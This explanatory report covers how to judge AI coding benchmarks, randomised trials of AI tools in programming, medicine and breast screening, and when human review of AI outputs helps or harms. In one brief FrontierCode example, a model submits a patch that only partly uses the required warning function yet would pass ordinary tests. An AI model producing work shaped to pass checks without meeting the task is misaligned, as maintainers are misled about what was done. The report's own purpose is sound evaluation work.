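The gap of 24 points can't be applied to current models, because the newest model METR had tested was more than a year old by December 2026 and agents had improved a great deal since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled person needs. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

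*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a newer maintainer study. It comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has an interest in how people judge such agents. The paper describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any condition marked essential scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted criteria it meets.

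Several of the grading methods address faults in SWE-bench. If an agent gives a function a different name from the one in the tests, a language model adjusts the tests to match. The grader also checks that the agent's own tests fail on the old code, as they should if they detect the bug. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to write a wrong patch that the grader accepts and a correct one that it rejects.

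In one task that shows what such grading can catch, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a maintainer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of this warning will go there.

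Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from 27 October, uses larger tasks and stricter conditions than the previous version, 1.1.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These are average scores, not the percentage of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails an essential condition scores zero, so an average of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts met all the essential conditions, and the true share could be much higher. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and 28 on the new one, so a buyer who saw only the old version could have greatly underestimated the gap between them on harder work.

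FrontierCode deliberately includes some requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and a neighbouring piece of code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such requirements are hard to distinguish from the wide tests that OpenAI counted as flaws. A requirement is fair if a competent engineer could work it out from the instructions and the code. An engineer could work out that the neighbouring bug needs fixing, but not that the task includes an unrelated issue someone happened to fix on the same day. Borderline cases need an experienced programmer's judgement, and other programmers may disagree.

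Human fixes are an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the original.

Two other late-2026 tests support the same conclusion. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on private code from real companies, so they are unlikely to have memorised the fixes. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. However, the test has only ten tasks, so replacing one could move the score by up to ten points. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

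These newer results support METR's general warning but don't confirm its figure. The best agents do very well when the task states everything that matters and a program can check the answer. They do worse when they have to infer what the maintainers want. The director can't tell from a test score alone which kind of work fills the company's list of bugs.

### Questions to ask about a coding score

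1. What exactly does a pass mean? Passing the project's tests, satisfying a language model and satisfying a maintainer are different achievements.
2. Which version and which tasks did the testers use? OpenAI reported GPT-5 on 477 of Verified's 500 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484.
3. Did the test setup change between the scores being compared? Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits in February 2026, and the results improved significantly with no change to the models.
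4. Could the agent have found the fix in its training data, in the project's history or online?
5. Has anyone tried to pass with a wrong patch and to fail with a right one? An agent that does nothing should score close to zero.
6. Who audited the tasks, and how did they choose which ones to examine? If they looked only at failures, they will have missed most of the weak tests.
7. What is the score on the sound tasks alone, and how close is it to the highest score that an honest agent could get?
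8. How do experts rate human work under the same conditions? Without the 68% for human fixes, METR's raw acceptance rates would have made the agents look worse than they were.
9. How many attempts did the agent have, and did anyone give it feedback? The answer should match how the buyer intends to use it.
10. Does the company that published the score sell the agent or a competing one, and can anyone else repeat the test?

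## Measuring what changes when the system is used

Even a carefully audited score measures only how a system performs alone. An engineering director buying a coding agent wants to know whether the team will get more done with it. METR's maintainer study could not measure this, because nobody in it worked with an agent.

A system that does well when tested alone can still change very little in use. Suppose the clinic's model lists the 100 appointments that patients are most likely to miss next week. If the receptionists already ring 80 of those patients, because they know who tends to forget, the model adds at most 20 calls. After too many false alarms, the receptionists may ignore the list or tick off calls they never made. Chatbots pose a further difficulty because their answers depend on what people type, and a worried patient describes an illness differently from someone writing an exam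 question.

### With the system and without it

Let *Y*(1) be the outcome of a case when people have the system and *Y*(0) the outcome of the same case when they don't. The effect of the system is the average difference:

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

For the clinic, *Y* might be whether a slot stands empty. The formula does not include the model's accuracy. "Without the system" means whatever people would do instead. The clinic's receptionists would decide for themselves, and a patient might use a search engine.

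The clinic can't observe the same appointment both with and without the model, so it has to compare groups. If absences fall from 10% to 8% after it installs the model, milder weather may be the reason. Comparing receptionists who like the model with those who avoid it is also unreliable, since they probably differ in other ways too. Random assignment deals with both problems because only chance can then make the groups differ at the start, and a confidence interval allows for chance.

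A field trial has five steps:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, and work out how many cases it takes to detect a difference worth having. With 1,000 appointments in each group, a fall from 10% to 8% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss it. With 4,000 in each, the margin is about 1.25.
2. Decide at random who gets the system, or for which cases.
3. Ask users what they expect beforehand and what they believe afterwards, and measure what actually happens.
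4. Keep going until people's habits have settled.
5. Repeat the trial after a major change to the model.

Trials of algorithmic assistance often neglect how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They split the total effect at a given time into an immediate effect, on someone who gets the system for the first time, and a habituation effect, the extra change in people who have had it all along. Suppose a warning system prevents 6 errors per 100 decisions when doctors first use it, but after six months they agree with whatever it suggests, and habituation adds 8 errors. The total effect is then 2 more errors per 100, although a one-week trial would have shown a benefit.

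A third quantity, the skilling effect, compares people who have just lost the system with people who never had it. If the first group does worse, the system has probably weakened their skills. To estimate all of these quantities, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to have the system throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at staggered times. This takes more participants than splitting people between "always" and "never", which is more efficient for estimating only the total.

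### Members of the public with medical chatbots

In a trial led from Oxford, nearly 1,300 people in the UK each read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used internet search engines.

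The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people using a chatbot identified the condition about a third of the time and chose the right action about 45% of the time, no better than the control group. The models did far better in standard tests without human users.

Participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed. Small differences in wording produced very different answers, and many replies mixed good advice with bad, which people struggled to tell apart. According to a press release on Nature Asia, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants gave incomplete or incorrect information and the models made some misleading statements. Tests with simulated patients had not predicted these problems.

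An invented example shows how a good model can produce such a poor result. Suppose 60% of users give the chatbot enough information, it then names the right condition 90% of the time, and 65% of users who see that condition among the suggestions pick it. If all other cases fail, the success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 35%. A model that never made a mistake would raise this only to 39%. Getting 90% of users to give enough information would raise it to 53% without improving the model.

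Rebecca Payne, a GP and the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. People who used search engines did no better than people who used chatbots, so the comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that these chatbots gave no advantage over the alternatives. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with a real headache can notice and report things that a written scenario leaves out. The three models date from 2024. A newer chatbot might ask better follow-up questions, and a new trial could test whether that helps.

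### Developers who were slower and felt faster

METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in early 2025, shows why researchers need to record beliefs as well as outcomes (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The developers first described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

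Becker and colleagues measured how long developers took to finish each task, including any changes that reviewers requested. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been slight. The raw difference was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were somewhat harder by the developers' own forecasts.

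Before the work, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, so a company that relied on their opinions would have reported a sizeable time saving.

Counting lines of code would probably also have misled the researchers into judging the tools a success, because developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour the work was forecast to take. Researchers should therefore choose the outcome measure before they know which one gives the most favourable result.

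Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, which left AI less to contribute. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code. The tools lacked knowledge that developers had never written down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Their optimism about AI probably contributed too, since they were free to stop using it whenever it didn't help. The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

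Each developer worked both with and without AI, so habits from one kind of task could have carried over to the other. Wang and Baiocchi show that such carryover can bias a trial that randomises case by case. The researchers who ran the developer trial looked for a learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor and found no clear sign of one. They also warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

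### What newer tools have changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

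Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR also considers the estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the keenest AI users stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

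For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them. Across all ten, AI would save 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks from the trial, AI would save 1 hour out of 14, or 7%. The coin toss is still fair, but the trial now measures the effect on an unrepresentative set of tasks.

The early trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found a 6% speedup in the second trial overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers withheld the tasks they expected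 AI to speed up most. METR thinks AI now speeds these developers up, probably by more than its figures show, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

Surveys give much higher numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some tasks take so little effort that people do them for the first time, such as building an elaborate dashboard that hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual.

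METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and each spent eight hours of active work making the same training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone did the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI. But the pilot measured only the newer model's advantage over the older one, on a single task where progress is easy to measure.

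Evidence from inside an AI developer is harder to interpret. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The study had no control group. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

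### A breast-screening trial that succeeded

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a procedure in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

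Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading. An analysis of the first 80,033 women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a later analysis, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists.

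Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93.

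The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate with standard reading, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval is just below 1.20, so AI support met the criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

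Sensitivity, here the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI support, at 80.5% against 73.8%. These figures nearly match those calculated from the rates of screen-detected and interval cancers, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5% and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) is 74.0%. But finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the extra cancers are harmless. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. It is more reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling more healthy women. It would take much longer to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

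### What separates the success from the failures

| | Medical chatbots | Coding tools, early 2025 | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose what the system saw | The participant | The developer | Nobody, since it scored every mammogram |
| What happened to its output | The participant interpreted it. | The developer checked and corrected it. | A fixed rule set the number of readers, and radiologists made the diagnosis. |
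| Work it removed | Some searching | Some writing and reading of code | Most second readings |
| Work it added | Describing the problem | Prompting, waiting and reviewing | Considering its marks |
| Result | No better than the control group | 19% slower | 44% less reading, and interval cancers within the agreed margin |

MASAI's software received the same kind of input in use as in testing, a complete mammogram, so its test performance was a reasonable guide to how it would sort patients. The chatbots' test performance depended on information that real users often left out. MASAI also specified what would happen after each score, so the hospital could save a reading without a radiologist first deciding whether to trust the software. A developer, by contrast, had to inspect each suggestion before it could save any time.

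These explanations are plausible, but three trials can't prove them. Breast screening is a narrower task than programming or advising the public, and radiologists have more training in their task than the chatbot users had in theirs. To isolate the effect of the procedure, researchers would have to keep the task and the model fixed and vary only how people use the model. In the chatbot trial, they could have given half the users a fixed list of questions to answer first. Pooled results from many experiments on people working with AI give a broader view than these three cases.

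### When models change faster than trials

MASAI's final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. It used version 1.7 of the software, and the vendor has since reached version 2.1. When the chatbot trial's results came out in February 2026, the models it had tested were well behind the best available. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite it three months later. METR's second trial gives this view some support, because its estimates for newer tools point in the opposite direction from the first trial's.

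Some of the delay comes from waiting for the outcome, since counting the cancers that appear within two years takes two years. An online trial with written scenarios, or an eight-hour programming task, avoids that wait. For slower outcomes, there are other ways to keep the evidence current.

An organisation that can't give a tool to every team at once can turn the roll-out into a trial by drawing lots for the order and comparing teams that have the tool with teams still waiting. Companies already adopt tools at different times, though seldom at random. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) used these differences in timing to study 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing changes at firms that adopted AI with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it.

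Coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30%, but the increase in completed work was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. A study that measured only lines of code, without following the code until it reached users, would have missed this gap. Code review had become the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and reviewers requested more changes. The method assumes that the firms would have followed similar paths without the agents. Assigning the agents at random would remove the need for that assumption.

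The clinic could also keep measuring after the roll-out by leaving a random 5% of its appointments off the model's list and comparing absences every month, which would show whether the benefit was fading. This works only while people accept going without the system, and METR expects such trials to become more expensive as work without AI takes relatively longer. Comparing each new model with the previous one, as in METR's pilot, avoids this expense but does not show the total effect.

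The best reply for a system like MASAI's is to test the procedure instead of one model. The trial evaluated a rule for deciding which mammograms need a second reader, and a hospital can keep that rule when the software changes. It can first run both versions on past mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* did this and found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had caught, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The shares for interval cancers were almost the same, 44.5% and 45.0%. These results give good reason to expect that the upgrade would still send most detectable cancers to two radiologists. They can't show whether radiologists would respond to the new version's marks in the same way, so the hospital would need to keep monitoring for that.

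A chatbot has no comparable rule around it. A new model may ask different questions and phrase its advice differently. The Oxford participants went wrong at those points, so a health service that adopted one would need to repeat the trial with real users.

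## When human review of individual outputs helps and when it does harm

A common remedy for an AI system's mistakes is to have a person approve each output before anyone acts on it. Reviewers can catch errors, but they can also overturn right answers, so review can do harm even though people often assume it can only help. When the system is accurate, reviewers have many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one, because most of the answers they see are already right.

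### The condition for a gain

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Accuracy after review is

$$a(1-w) + (1-a)\,c$$

which is higher than *a* only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,w$$

Suppose the AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the reviewer corrects half of the 50 errors. Review then raises accuracy only if the reviewer changes fewer than 25 of the 950 right answers (about 2.6%) to wrong ones. If the reviewer makes 5% of them wrong, accuracy falls from 95% to about 92.8%.

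| AI's accuracy | Largest *w* at which review still helps, if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The reviewer who changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones would have been useful when the system was 80% accurate, correcting 100 errors per 1,000 cases and introducing 40. After an upgrade to 95% accuracy, the same reviewer does harm, even while reviewing as well as before.

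An organisation can measure *c* and *w* by slipping in cases whose answers it already knows. Estimating a *w* of 2.6% to within one percentage point takes about 1,000 right answers, so a short trial is not enough. The condition gives both kinds of mistake equal weight and leaves out the reviewer's time.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most resembled case review.

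The experiments measured success in different ways, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual results are, with a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means one group scored 5 points higher on average.

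On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the difference. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each.

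| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

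Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. The new review updates itself, with AI agents finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

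The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because fewer than 9% of the comparisons included a result for the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The baseline is also a little too demanding, since chance partly determines whether the person or the AI does better alone in any one experiment, and a manager may not know in advance which to choose. Results varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts the result at a particular hospital or company. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. As a sanity check, the researchers themselves reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage.

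Some of the losses may be due to how the experiments were set up. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Participants in a typical study saw 30 cases in a single session and were never told the right answers, so they could not learn when the AI tended to be wrong. Only 10 of the papers gave such feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations without feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the interval included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain these results.

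Many real reviewers get no feedback either. A judge who overrules an algorithm and detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have offended if released, whereas a receptionist who takes a patient off the clinic's call list finds out within days whether the patient came.

### When people are right and the AI is wrong

Human review can improve on an AI's answers only when the AI is wrong and a person would be right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long documents and the ability to detect deception. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times, and three to five people recruited online also answered it.

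The researchers left out 300 questions that the model almost always got right, used 40% of the rest to tune their methods, and tested them on the remaining 952. The model's most frequent answer was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then chose between the two answers according to how confident each side was. The best version of this rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the true gain could be zero.

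People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the better answer would have scored about 78%. The confidence rule achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

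People who saw the model's suggestions did little better than the model alone. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, participants scored 28.4% by themselves and 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. They had mostly adopted good suggestions, and there was little sign that they had become better at catching bad ones.

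These participants were not experts, and some of the questions were at the level of a science doctorate. Specialists might have been right more often where the model was wrong. The participants were also better than the model at noticing manipulation and signs of everyday fraud in two of the three sets of deception questions, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations.

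### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias lowers *c* in the review condition. The report illustrates it with an experiment on 2,784 people, which *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes in full.

Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly suggested by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored each participant on seven suggestions, four of them wrong. To reject a suggestion, half the participants only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right value.

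The extra work made people correct fewer errors (lowering *c*), as automation bias would predict, but it also made them overturn fewer right suggestions (lowering *w*). Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but about the same as the other group's after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. For a system that is 95% accurate, lowering *w* by one point improves overall accuracy as much as raising *c* by 19 points. Making it slightly harder to overturn an answer could therefore improve the review of a very accurate system, though this experiment did not test one.

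The same caution applies to the finding about attitudes. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, because they caught more errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but this lowered their accuracy only slightly because most of the suggestions were wrong. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, those rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught.

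Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. One correct suggestion took specialist knowledge to recognise as correct, and 79% of participants rejected it. An organisation that tests its reviewers with obvious slips will therefore overestimate how well they catch subtle errors.

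Experts doing their own work seem to suffer less from automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies but not in four others. In all four, specialists were doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Many of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

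As a system improves, even a conscientious employee has less reason to check its outputs closely. The economist Gérard Cachon explains in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that careful checking becomes less likely to find an error, so employers have to pay more to motivate it. Someone who checks 200 outputs a day will encounter about ten errors a day if the system is 95% accurate, but about one a week if it is 99.9% accurate.

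### Why reviewers reject good advice

Reviewers can also rely on the AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and their collaborators gave hundreds of professional radiologists an AI tool that was better than about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the radiologists did about as well with the tool as without it. On average, they adjusted their assessments too little in response to its predictions.

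They also didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist and an AI each put one patient's chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, the second adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who multiplies the odds anyway counts the shadow twice and becomes overconfident. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have, could sometimes be more useful.

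*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found similar resistance in 10 datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they rejected most of both.

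The order of events probably helps explain the apparent contrast with automation bias. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people saw the AI's figure at the outset and could accept it without working anything out. People who have already formed a view have something to defend. A reviewer's *c* and *w* therefore depend partly on the procedure, and an organisation can change them without hiring anyone new.

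### The dispute over rules that require review

Many governments require human oversight of algorithms despite this evidence. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these rules call for. He also argues that the rules do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because an official will check it, and the vendor and policymakers then face less pressure to answer for its mistakes.

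Crootof and colleagues call a related error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm lacks a human strength such as flexibility, and add a human to supply it. But the combination has problems of its own, such as a reviewer with too little time or information to disagree. Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to first decide what the person is there to do. The person might correct errors, take over when the system fails, explain the decision, treat those affected with dignity, answer for the outcome or deliberately slow things down. These jobs can conflict, and someone who is meant to slow a process down should not have a quota of 200 cases a day.

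Supporters of review can reply that accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves accept that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very costly errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. If a corrected error saves *H* units of harm and a spoiled right answer causes *h*, the review condition becomes

$$(1-a)\,c\,H > a\,w\,h$$

Suppose the AI is 99% accurate, and the reviewer corrects 30% of its errors and overturns 2% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 3 errors and overturns about 20 right answers, so accuracy falls to 97.3%. Review is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as an overturned right answer, which could be true if the error is a missed cancer and the overturned answer leads to a repeat scan. But *c* must then be the share of serious errors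 that the reviewer corrects, which may be far below 30%.

Accountability is a second reason. A court or professional body can hold a doctor, but not a piece of software, responsible for a decision. Green's second objection is a serious problem for this argument, because the reviewer may take the blame for choices that the vendor and the agency made. A named reviewer strengthens accountability only if they have the time, information and authority to decide differently, and if the people who chose the system remain answerable too.

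People also need a way to contest decisions. The Dutch parents whom a fraud-detection system wrongly accused could not challenge the incorrect data behind the accusations. Someone who hears an appeal is better placed than someone who approves every output. The person affected can supply facts the system never had, which raises *c*. Appeals also come mostly from people who think the system got their case wrong, so the AI is probably less accurate on those cases than overall, which makes the condition easier to meet. This is a good argument for a right to appeal, but it doesn't show that a person should approve every decision in advance.

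### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the law classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*; artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

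The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. In general, the article does not require a person to approve each output, so a company could comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary. It also sets no minimum number of errors an overseer should catch. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it, so a company that wants evidence of effective oversight would have to measure *c* and *w* for its own staff.

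These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

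### Dividing the work

If people and an AI are good at different parts of a task, each can do the part it does better. In the October 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results than the others, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 review, only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could have been due to chance.

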